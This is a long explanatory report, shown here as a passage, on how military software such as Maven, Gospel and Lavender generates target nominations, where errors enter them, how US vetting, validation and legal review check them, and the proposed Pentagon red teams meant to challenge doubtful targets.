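# Red-Teaming and Adversarial Review of Machine-Generated Target Lists

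## How software produces target lists and how errors get into them

Adversarial review of a target list is a proposed safeguard in which a separate group, the red team, tries to show that entries on the list are wrong before anyone attacks them. It was proposed in response to software taking over work that analysts used to do largely by hand, comparing photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports to assemble target lists. Several armed forces now use target-generation systems, which search such data and propose people, vehicles or places as targets for human approval. Each proposal, with the evidence offered for it, is called a nomination. Staffs put nominations through two established checks. In vetting, intelligence staff check that the information behind a target is accurate. In validation, staff check that striking the target serves the commander's aims and that the law and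 the rules of engagement allow it.

The software appeals to militaries because it lets fewer people work faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using the Maven Smart System could match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The same software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

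### One nomination, from database to approval

That software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. It is the best documented of the systems now in use, and published accounts describe it in enough detail to follow one nomination from start to finish. The example here uses an invented warehouse but real steps and screens.

Four years ago an intelligence agency recorded the warehouse as a militia's arms depot. The militia has since left and a grain merchant rents the building, but nobody has amended the record. Fixed sites often enter the process through records like this one, long before any software runs. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays a description of US planning by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. In his account, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible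 targets, along with no-strike lists of places that forces may not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Maven checks such databases against other sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, CSIS reports. The user sees a map and can switch each kind of data on and off.

The next step is detection. A drone films three lorries in the warehouse yard, and a computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise types of object in images, puts a yellow box around each one. Each box is a guess, and its quality varies with conditions. Military Times cites Pentagon data, public since 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures describe an older version of Maven. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed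 detection getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. A program's confidence score is also a poor guide to its accuracy. An experimental US Air Force targeting program was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%.

Data fusion then links the detection to other information the system holds about the same location. The lorries are at the coordinates of the old depot record, and a phone that the agency associates with a militia member has connected to a nearby mast. Before Maven, analysts had to collect such items from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data. Now the analyst sees the lorries, depot marker and phone on one map. These items seem to corroborate one another, but the depot record is four years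 old, anyone may own a lorry, and the phone may belong to a man who lives down the road.

Turning a detection into a nomination takes a few clicks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in March 2026. According to Flecto's unofficial transcript, *Multi-Domain AI*, he told the audience that a left click, a right click and another left click put the detection into the workflow. The detection then becomes a card on a board whose columns run from planned and urgent targets through execution to completion.

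The software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could reach the warehouse by time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. These factors all concern how to strike. The ranking in the public demonstration does not account for the age of the depot record, so a poorly evidenced target can come with an excellent strike option.

In the sequence Joshi describes, a specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planning and operations staffs turn the result into orders. US policy requires humans to select all targets. How much this human selection adds depends on how the person approving the targets reviews them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven. She described an army targeter who began as a sceptic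 and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each item.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and to believe, evidence that fits what one already thinks. In the invented case, the same officer can easily show both, taking the yellow boxes and the depot marker as settled (automation bias) and reading covered lorries as arms deliveries because he already has a depot in mind (confirmation bias).

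### What is publicly known of Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The official account stresses human control. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo that gives the system stable funding and reports that every US regional command already uses it. Press reports disagree about the role of Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Defense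 One, following Joshi, says that Claude makes no targeting recommendations and serves as an interface that coordinates the other modules. The Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, and Anthropic has challenged the order in court, so another model may fill that role.

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with places. In a public statement, the IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, says that it first used the tool in operations in 2021, and that the tool combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that an analyst might focus on. It says the analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result before it goes to a commander. The Jerusalem Post, relaying reporting by *The Washington Post*, describes Gospel more broadly, as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from several algorithms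 and that analysts can query. The legal commentary *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) infers from public evidence alone that Gospel is an aggregator that connects people with places, and considers it probable that in Gaza the place would often be a militant's family home.

Accounts differ most sharply over Lavender, which deals with people. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a threshold as a suspected militant. The officers said the human check often consisted of confirming that the person was a man, and that a second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when he reached home. Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts. The IDF denies using any system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It calls Lavender a database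 that cross-references existing intelligence, and says being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

The IDF and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the human check may partly be about different things, since the IDF's statement describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they say they did. A unit under pressure can spend only a few seconds on each suggestion even if the rules require it to examine every one independently. Public evidence does not establish how often that happened.

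### Four errors and where they enter

A red team looks for four kinds of error. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Meaning | Example | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | The person or object is not what the list says it is | A model labels a water tanker as a missile carrier | Detection; also the later step of locating a person |
| Stale intelligence | The information was once true of the target but no longer is | A house keeps the label "command post" a year after the commander moved out | The database, from which fusion carries it forward |
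| Proxy-signature error | An observable trait stands in for military status, and this person or object has the trait for some other reason | A delivery driver uses the same garage as militia drivers and scores as one of them | The choice of traits, before the software runs; it surfaces in scoring |
| Civilian object wrongly listed | Something that is not a military objective is on the list | Analysts enter a bakery as a supply base because soldiers buy bread there | The decision on what counts as a military objective, or a gap in the no-strike list |

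Much of the work of producing a target list happens before the software processes any data. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into stages: deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing a method for sorting individuals into those classes, choosing the features to sort by, sorting the individuals, and finally identifying and locating the target. A failure at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian. Software can also generalise wrongly from a true case. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the example of fighters misusing a single ambulance, after which a system might treat all ambulances as legitimate objectives.

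Wolf also points to a difference between software and a soldier on the ground. A soldier who meets a fighter normally has one question to answer, either "does this person belong to the enemy force?" or "is this the man we are looking for?". When a system picks people out of stored data, both questions arise, and the nomination is right only if the man in the records is a member of the enemy force and the person at the given address is that man. As a hypothetical example, if each answer were right 95% of the time and the mistakes were independent, about one nomination in ten would be wrong (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

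The categories overlap, partly because misidentification, stale intelligence and proxy signatures describe how an error happens, while a wrongly listed civilian object is a result. In the grain warehouse case, stale intelligence put a civilian object on the list. If the militia member's phone tipped the analyst towards nominating the warehouse, a proxy signature also contributed. These errors can also occur where harm to civilians is not at issue, as when a model mistakes one kind of military vehicle for another. Knowing which piece of evidence to recheck matters more to a reviewer than knowing which label fits.

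Errors can also enter a target list when the software works correctly. In the warehouse example, the vision model correctly identified lorries, the fusion step matched the correct coordinates, and the ranking chose the quickest aircraft. Each component would have passed a test. The fault was in the record, which every later step used without checking. Early reporting on the strike that hit a girls' school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026 describes a fault of this type, with outdated information in a Defense Intelligence Agency record. When several checks draw on one faulty record, they repeat its mistake, which is called a common-source error, so their agreement is very weak evidence that the record is right.

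### The legal duty to verify

The main written rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military ones and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking them. People bear this duty whatever software they use. Wolf argues that it covers every stage of the process, since careful work at one stage achieves little if the next is careless. He gives the example of a factory that lawyers correctly judge to be a military objective but that pilots, flying high for their own safety, confuse with a similar civilian one.

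A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations, including slower operations. On Wolf's reading, this means that its benefit to civilians must outweigh the military disadvantage. The legal case for a red team therefore depends on how many wrong nominations it finds and how much time and staff it uses. The IDF has argued that what matters is the wider targeting process, in which staff verify a target the same way whether or not software suggested it. Wolf accepts that human operators remain essential, but holds that there are some precautions they cannot take themselves, such as returning to a slower classification method if it produces fewer false positives.

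Under Article 57(2)(b), the duty continues after an attack is approved. Forces must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An objection raised after approval can therefore still require them to cancel or suspend the attack if it exposes one of these errors.

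Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Under Article 52(3), attackers must also presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action. Article 52(2) requires a military objective to make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction to offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's past use, as shown in an old record, does not meet this test.

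More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, fills part of the gap. Wolf thinks it probably includes the duty to verify, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's law of war manual originally denied that custom contained a presumption of civilian status, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The IDF says that its procedures require feasible precautions, and it defines military objectives in words close to the first test of Article 52(2). According to the Red Cross study of customary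 law, Israel holds that the presumption applies only where the commander sees significant doubt, which is narrower than the treaty's rule.

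## What existing target review checks and what it leaves out

The duty to verify leaves each armed force to decide who does the checking and how. The United States has published more of its procedure than most countries, chiefly in two Joint Chiefs of Staff texts. *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out how staffs should build, check and list targets. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the doctrine for the whole process, from the commander's objectives to the assessment after a strike. When the 2016 instruction became public, Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) highlighted its bolded warning that carelessness in developing targets can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

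Newer editions may be in force. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025), an article on international humanitarian law by a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, also relies on older public texts because updated ones have limited release. The steps below are the published procedure, and a headquarters in 2026 may work somewhat differently.

### Building the file

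Any US command, service or agency can nominate something for development as a target. Analysts then open an electronic folder for its intelligence, planning and legal information and enter the target in a central database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Development has basic, intermediate and advanced stages. At each stage analysts must supply a minimum set of data, from an initial identification at the basic stage to the detail needed for an attack at the advanced stage.

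Before a nomination can go further, the headquarters must put it through a quality-control review that is independent of the people who prepared it. That independence makes the review resemble a red team, but the reviewers check whether the file meets the intermediate standard and whether the analysts have documented it properly. They return a failed nomination with detailed feedback. A nomination that passes goes on the candidate target list.

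The hypothetical grain warehouse from the previous section would probably pass review. Its file is complete, with correct coordinates, a function code, a recent picture of lorries and a reference to the agency that first recorded the site. But the function code, which marks the site as an arms depot, is four years out of date.

### Vetting by the intelligence agencies

Vetting is the step where people outside the headquarters review the intelligence. The headquarters sends about 20 candidates at a time to a group of agencies that always includes the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). It can invite others, such as the State Department, but does not need their votes. The agencies normally have ten working days to answer. A headquarters can demand an answer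 within 48 hours if it explains why, but citing "operational necessity" is not enough.

The agencies examine nine elements of each file. These are the target's identification, location, function, description, role for the enemy, significance within the wider enemy system, component parts, the expected effect of striking it, and the sources. Each agency then votes on whether the file describes the target accurately, judging only from its own kind of intelligence:

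- "Concur" means that it agrees.
- "Concur with comments" means that it agrees but has noticed minor errors or has something to add.
- "Nonconcur" means that it disagrees, and it must give its reasons.
- "Abstain" means that it has no expertise on this type of target or no intelligence against which to check the file, and it must say so.

The headquarters may not count an agency's failure to answer as an abstention. Staff must record that no vote arrived and tell the officer who decides on validation. The published procedure sets no minimum number of concurring votes, so a target could go forward with one concurring vote and three abstentions.

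Two features limit what vetting can find. Agencies base their votes on intelligence they already produce, and a request for a vote does not oblige them to collect more. The question they answer is also framed to seek confirmation, since the instruction has them say whether their reporting confirms that the entity performs its recorded function for the enemy. In the warehouse case, an agency with an intercept of the militia discussing its move would vote against, but an agency with only the recent photograph would see lorries at a depot, which fits the record.

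### Whether vetting is optional

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of the Minab school strike, describes vetting as an optional part of US procedure. The 2018 doctrine supports this. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define vetting as "an optional process" that the commander starts for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or possible civilian as well as military use. They advise against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and divert analysts from high-risk cases.

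In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also let commanders forgo vetting, but they recommend against doing so and warn that it may significantly increase the commander's operational risk. They list vetting among the necessary steps, and both texts describe validation as a check of candidates that have been vetted. A staff officer could easily conclude from either one that vetting is routine, but neither makes it compulsory.

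The commander can also disregard the result, because under the 2018 doctrine the agencies' answers clarify the risk and uncertainty of a strike but do not restrict the commander's authority to order it. Four votes of "nonconcur" would not by themselves stop the process. They would make it much harder for the commander to claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target, so the legal duty to verify gives the votes some force that the procedure does not.

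The drawback of vetting only high-risk targets is that somebody must first suspect a target is high-risk. An old entry with settled coordinates and a plain military label does not raise suspicion, so the warehouse would look like one of the safer items on the list.

It is not publicly known whether US Central Command started vetting before its strikes on Iran. The Decoder reports that the command reviewed its targets in some form, and that a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

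### Validation and the three lists

Validation is compulsory, and an entry remains a candidate until an authorised officer validates it. The joint force commander, who leads forces from more than one service, holds this authority and can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The officer uses the target folder, the legal adviser's recommendation and any vetting votes to judge the target's military purpose and legality.

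Staffs validate a target twice, first for planning and later for engagement, when it joins the prioritised list of targets that forces will attack. The two approvals are separate because conditions around a target, such as the likely harm to civilians, keep changing. A factory that is a sound military objective in a plan may therefore be a bad one to strike in a particular week.

A validated target goes on one of two lists. The joint target list holds targets with no restrictions on engagement. The restricted target list holds valid targets that forces may attack only within stated limits, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult another agency first. These limits do not mean that the target's identity is in doubt. One example of a restricted target in the doctrine is a mobile phone tower that the enemy uses but that friendly forces also need.

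The intelligence staff develops and maintains the no-strike list. Staff check targets against it during planning and again before a short-notice strike. A place may be listed because of law or only because of policy, so Germany entered a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, to make clear that attacking a listed place is not always illegal. A place can also lose its protection, for example if soldiers turn a school into a barracks.

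The no-strike list protects only the sites that someone has put on it. US staffs keep it in MIDB, the same database that holds their target lists, which gives each site a category code for its function. Some codes mark a site as eligible for protection. If a school still carries the code of a military building, that mistake can both put it on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. Comparing the two lists would not reveal the error.

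There is also no prescribed list for candidates that fail validation. Staff record the result in the database and may, in certain cases, move the entry to the no-strike list. The lack of a list matters more when software proposes targets, because a program that searches the same data again may nominate the same candidate unless someone has corrected the underlying record.

### Estimating the harm to civilians nearby

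Collateral damage estimation is a method for predicting the harm a weapon will do to civilians and civilian property around a target. The 2018 doctrine requires an estimate for every target for which planners have chosen a weapon. Trained analysts produce it from the target's location, the surrounding buildings and people, and the weapon's characteristics. Their five-day qualification course includes about 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the governing instruction, several editions after the public Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015).

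The estimate informs the commander's decision, but doctrine forbids deciding on a strike by numbers alone when the strike may kill civilians. If the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The analyst estimates harm around the target and takes the target's own status as given. If the file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, the people inside may not count as civilians, and the estimate for a precise weapon that damages only that building could be misleadingly low. An analyst who studies the surroundings closely may still notice a playground or a queue of parents, but catching the error this way would be a lucky by-product of the work.

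### Lawyers, the board and the commander

The staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Legal review happens at validation and again when planners assign forces and weapons to targets. The lawyer assesses whether an attack would be lawful given the facts in the file. According to Voss, this leaves a weakness because lawyers and commanders both depend heavily on intelligence assessments, and may give too much weight to vague or incorrect ones if they do not understand how analysts reached them.

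The law does not let those who decide on an attack simply trust the target file. A 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Voss quotes, accepts that they cannot know every target personally, but says that even slight doubt obliges them to call for more information and that their evaluation of the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy". A lawyer can ask how old a photograph is or what else a lorry might be carrying, but the published procedure gives the lawyer no separate way to find out.

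The joint targeting coordination board, usually led by a deputy commander or the head of operations, brings together the services, staff sections and sometimes allies. A commander can choose not to have one. Its job is to keep the different parts of the force working to the same priorities, and it should avoid getting too involved in tactical decisions. In the doctrine's model agenda, the board discusses progress over the last 24 hours, the commander's intentions for the next 72, the plans of each part of the force, and finally the list of targets. Intelligence agencies should get a chance to raise their concerns again at the board, especially if much time has passed since validation.

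The commander, or a delegate, must then approve the prioritised list, reject it or approve it with changes. According to the 2018 doctrine, removing one seemingly isolated target may make the whole list ineffective, because planners chose the targets to work together, and a different set may be needed for the same effect. This is sound advice about military effect, but it means that anyone arguing for the removal of a doubtful entry has to address the effect on the whole list as well as the evidence for that entry.

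Staff must also keep the list current. Each headquarters sets an age limit for the intelligence behind its targets. When a target passes the limit, staff notify the validation authority and remove it, and it should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. This is the only rule aimed at stale intelligence, and its effectiveness depends on the limit each headquarters chooses and on how thoroughly analysts re-examine the target. An analyst could, for instance, add a new photograph to the warehouse's file, see the same roof, and renew the target without noticing that the original assessment was wrong.

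### What happens at short notice

The procedure above is for deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that staffs know about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, usually within the 24-hour period already under way. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The most recent manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, but the 2018 doctrine describes the steps in detail.

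In the find step, a sensor detects something that may be a target. In the fix step, operators point more sensors at it to establish where and what it is. They must obtain a positive identification, meaning one based on observed characteristics such as appearance, electronic emissions or an automatic friend-or-foe signal. Operators then track the target while staff work through the target step, which repeats most of the earlier review in shortened form. Staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, compare it with the no-strike and restricted lists, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. They can do these tasks in parallel.

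When a target is urgent, outside review is the first step to be dropped. Even an expedited vote of the agencies takes up to 48 hours, although the instruction allows for quicker requests. The coordination board is not involved, because it handles future operations and leaves the current day's changes to the operations staff. If one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may find and identify the target almost simultaneously, and the approval process is much shorter. Commanders are meant to compensate by deciding as much as they can in advance, including the criteria for urgent targets and the level of risk they will accept.

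One advantage of a short-notice strike over a planned one is that somebody is looking at the target at the time, so a crew may see that a vehicle has left or that children are in the yard. Planned targets go through the same steps before an attack, but to confirm earlier decisions and sometimes to change or cancel them. National doctrines differ on how much they require at this stage. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine stating that positive identification must always take place during mission planning and execution only for dynamic targeting.

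A crew watching from above is still poorly placed to judge a proxy signature. If a man is targeted because his phone habits resemble a militant's, watching him drive to a garage adds little, since a delivery driver would look the same.

### The red card and the bombing of Hawija

Coalitions add a check from outside the commanding nation. Each country that contributes aircraft can post a representative at the headquarters with the authority to "play the red card", which means refusing to let that country's forces carry out a strike. The representative may object because of national law, policy or doubts about the target. A red card is stronger than a vetting vote because it stops that country's forces from carrying out the strike, but it normally binds only the objecting country, so the target can stay on the list and another partner may attack it.

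A Dutch air strike in Iraq shows what people with this power can miss. In June 2015 the Royal Netherlands Air Force bombed a car-bomb factory in the town of Hawija, as part of the US-led campaign against Islamic State. The attack set off a huge secondary explosion. It killed at least 70 civilians, injured hundreds and destroyed large parts of the surrounding neighbourhood, according to Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025), in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*.

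A Dutch officer held the red card and could have kept Dutch aircraft out of the attack. An officer in that role needs only the file to check a proposed strike against national rules, including whether the collateral damage estimate is within the permitted limit. Checking the file's facts requires separate information, and the Dutch relied heavily on American intelligence for their targets in Iraq. The officer could judge whether the strike was acceptable if the file was accurate, but had much less information for checking its accuracy.

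After early denials and growing public anger, the Dutch government set up the Sorgdrager Commission in 2020 at parliament's request. The commission reported in January 2025 and attributed the harm to systemic shortcomings, including a misinterpretation of the target's surroundings and structural failures in intelligence and oversight. It also criticised legal and political accountability and the reparation paid to victims. These findings support the view that the usefulness of the right to refuse depends on the information behind it.

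Hawija is an awkward case for advocates of red teams, though. The building was what the target file said it was, so none of the four errors in the previous section applies. A red team that tested only the target's identity, age, signature and legal status would have raised no objection. Voss treats such cases as distinct from misidentification, giving the example of secondary explosions from explosives that nobody knew were inside a building. At Hawija the explosives were the reason for the strike. To be useful, a red team would have had to ask how much the factory held and who lived within reach of the blast, and it would have needed a brief that went beyond the four errors.

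### Which steps look for which errors

The table rates how each step handles each of the four errors. "Looks" means that the procedure directs someone to search for the error. "By chance" means that a reviewer might notice it while doing something else. "Same record" means that the step relies on the record behind the nomination and would tend to repeat its mistake. The ratings are judgements based on the published procedures. Nobody has published measurements of how often each step catches each error.

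| Step | Misidentification | Stale intelligence | Proxy-signature error | Civilian object wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control of the file | Same record | Same record | Same record | Same record |
| Vetting, if the commander asks for it | Looks | Looks, in reporting the agencies already hold | By chance | Looks |
| Validation and legal review | Same record | Same record | Same record | Looks, but at the same record |
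| No-strike list check | By chance | Same record | By chance | Looks, but often at the same record |
| Collateral damage estimation | By chance | By chance | By chance | By chance |
| Coordination board and commander | Same record | Same record | Same record | Same record |
| Age limit on intelligence | By chance | Looks | By chance | By chance |
| Identification at short notice | Looks | By chance | By chance | By chance |
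| Red card | Same record, unless the nation has its own intelligence | Same record, with the same exception | Same record, with the same exception | Looks, but usually at the same record |

The column for proxy signatures is the only one with no step that checks for the error. Sources are among the nine elements of vetting, so an agency could object that a target rests on thin evidence, but none of the nine covers other possible explanations for the evidence. This is a serious omission for software-generated lists, because a system that scores people by their traits can produce this error in large numbers, even if the data in each file is accurate.

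The other columns show that several steps search for wrongly listed civilian objects, but most work from the same record, so an error in that record would probably get past all of them. The number of steps might therefore give a commander false reassurance. Vetting is the only review before approval that brings in other organisations' intelligence on the target's function. However, a commander may leave it out, and software puts it under more pressure than any other review because a normal vetting batch is about 20 targets.

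A red team would therefore add most by doing two jobs that nobody now has. It would look for an innocent explanation of the evidence, particularly where a target rests on a signature. It would also search outside the file for evidence against the nomination, whether in another agency's archive or on a public map, which software might search automatically. Voss similarly advises decision-makers to ask whether any intelligence they receive has alternative explanations, and what other intelligence could support or disprove the assessment. A commander with hundreds of targets to approve cannot pursue these questions personally for each one, which is a reason to give them to a separate team.

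### The case that proper vetting is enough

Many targeting professionals could reasonably reply that this describes vetting done badly. The four standard agencies have different sources and do not work for the commander who wants the strike. They must give reasons when they disagree and say when they have nothing to check the file against. Voss notes that analysts who follow their professional standards should already be able to supply alternative explanations and the uncertainties in an assessment. On this view, it makes more sense to make vetting compulsory, give the agencies more analysts and connect their databases than to add another review of the same files.

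Staffing strengthens the argument. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A red team would need the same scarce people, and if it took them from the vetting agencies, it could weaken the better-established check.

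Compulsory vetting would close part of the gap, probably the larger part for buildings and other fixed sites. But the agencies would still answer the same question. An agency that shares the original mistake will concur in good faith, and one with no reporting on a site will abstain, so the commander learns only that nobody has contradicted the file. An objection would still not have the power to stop a target. The agencies could be told to search for contrary evidence and explain what else a signature might mean, but that would be adversarial review under the name of vetting.

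The disagreement is over whether serious mistakes happen because staffs skip or rush the existing checks, or because the checks test for the wrong thing. The Minab case does not yet settle this. If Central Command did not vet the school, the argument for enforcing the present procedure becomes much stronger. If the agencies did vet it and agreed that it was a naval building, while an analyst's warning to the contrary was in a tool not linked to the target database, then careful vetting of the kind the instruction describes was not enough.

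## The proposed red team: origins, independence and power to stop a strike

The idea of assigning someone to challenge the choice of target grew out of a mistaken US drone strike. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the war in Afghanistan, the strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. US forces believed his white Toyota was a threat to Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans a few days earlier.

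Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. According to a November 2021 Associated Press report, he found no misconduct or negligence, but he did find breakdowns in communication and in how staff identified the target. He attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, since the team took what they saw as support for the intelligence they already had. He recommended adding a person to the strike cell whose job is to question such conclusions and point out that the activity on the screen might be hostile but "could also be very benign".

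Said was thinking of quick strikes in self-defence. The person assigned to raise doubts would have been able to object but would have had no stated power to stop a strike. Said was also cautious about how much difference more doubt would have made in Kabul. An official familiar with his report said that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike.

### From one doubter to a Pentagon plan

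In January 2022 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered a wider plan for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon's resulting *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) has 11 objectives. Objective 5 deals with target misidentification, including the role of confirmation bias and other mental habits.

Under Objective 5, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare) were to write red-teaming policies covering the whole targeting process. The Pentagon called red teaming "an independent function" that would sometimes be a deliberate step in the targeting cycle but would be "continuous in nature". This went well beyond Said's recommendation to add a doubter to the team for an urgent strike, because the commands' red teams could examine planned targets long before any aircraft took off.

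The Pentagon also proposed a definition for its joint intelligence doctrine, describing a red team as specially trained staff who explore alternatives to plans from the perspective of adversaries, the civilian environment and others. The team could act as a "devil's advocate" and "generalized contrarian", but would normally support plans, operations and intelligence. Commands below the level of a joint task force could assemble one as needed.

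This definition is broader than adversarial review of a target list. A team that fits it might study how an enemy would respond to an invasion plan and never open a target folder. The definition also describes a staff that supports decisions but has no authority to put a target on hold.

The plan included several supporting measures:

- The Army would set up a school to train red-team members for the whole department and to develop methods for both low- and high-intensity wars.
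- Commands would publish policies on positive identification that dealt with bias and with how certain staff must be about a target's location and function.
- The Joint Staff would standardise the words that operations and intelligence staffs use for levels of certainty.
- Troops would receive training on cognitive bias before and during deployment.

The Pentagon saw an immediate need for two red-team posts at each of eight combatant commands, 16 in all. In the longer term, it expected to need four at each combatant command and four at each subordinate headquarters responsible for joint fires, subject to a study of staffing needs. A later section considers whether four people could examine a modern target list. The eight commands did not include Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026),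 that command has since killed more than 200 civilians at sea on suspicion of drug trafficking.

The Pentagon said explicitly that the plan did not imply that existing practice was unlawful or that the new measures were legally required. A future defence secretary could therefore drop them as a matter of policy, though under Wolf's reading of feasible precautions the law could still require a red team that proved effective and required few resources.

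### What became of the plan

The Pentagon followed the plan in December 2023 with DoD Instruction 3000.17, a permanent instruction setting out each office's duties. Just Security reports that the legal and policy framework for reducing civilian harm remains intact on paper, while the resources for it have "drastically diminished since early 2025". Commands may therefore have duties that they lack the staff to carry out.

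The red-team posts were vulnerable from the start because the 2022 figures were estimates that depended on later budgets, and the Army had not yet worked out what its school would cost. There is little public evidence of how many of the 16 posts the commands filled or whether the school opened. The reported cuts affected the programme as a whole, so they probably affected the red-team posts too, but this is an inference.

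The cuts came as the military was relying more heavily on software to find targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, whose disagreements act as checks and balances. Software may consider the same factors, but people can hardly see how it reached its answer. On this argument, a command that replaces planners with software loses some of the people who used to object, and it may need to appoint someone to raise objections.

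### What Congress has proposed for software-generated targets

Six Senate bills in 2026 dealt with military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, comes closest to providing for a review of doubtful target nominations. It would class software that recommends targets for lethal operations as a high-consequence use of AI. A senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve such software in writing before the military used it in operations. Each application would also need an accountable human decision-maker or chain of decision-makers, with "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review".

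That requirement would help with nominations that already look doubtful. A vehicle labeled a missile carrier with 55% confidence would be a natural candidate for further review, but the grain warehouse would not, because nothing about it would make the software report uncertainty. The Air Force program described earlier showed that a system can also be very confident while mostly wrong. The bill does not specify who does the further review, so a command could assign it to the staff who made the nomination or to a red team.

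When Defense One published *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), Gillibrand had no co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the annual defence bill. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would create something closer to a hold, but for weapons instead of lists. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, an autonomous weapon unable to complete an attack within its authorised area, targets and time would have to stop until its operator and commander, who would already be running the attack, had reviewed the situation.

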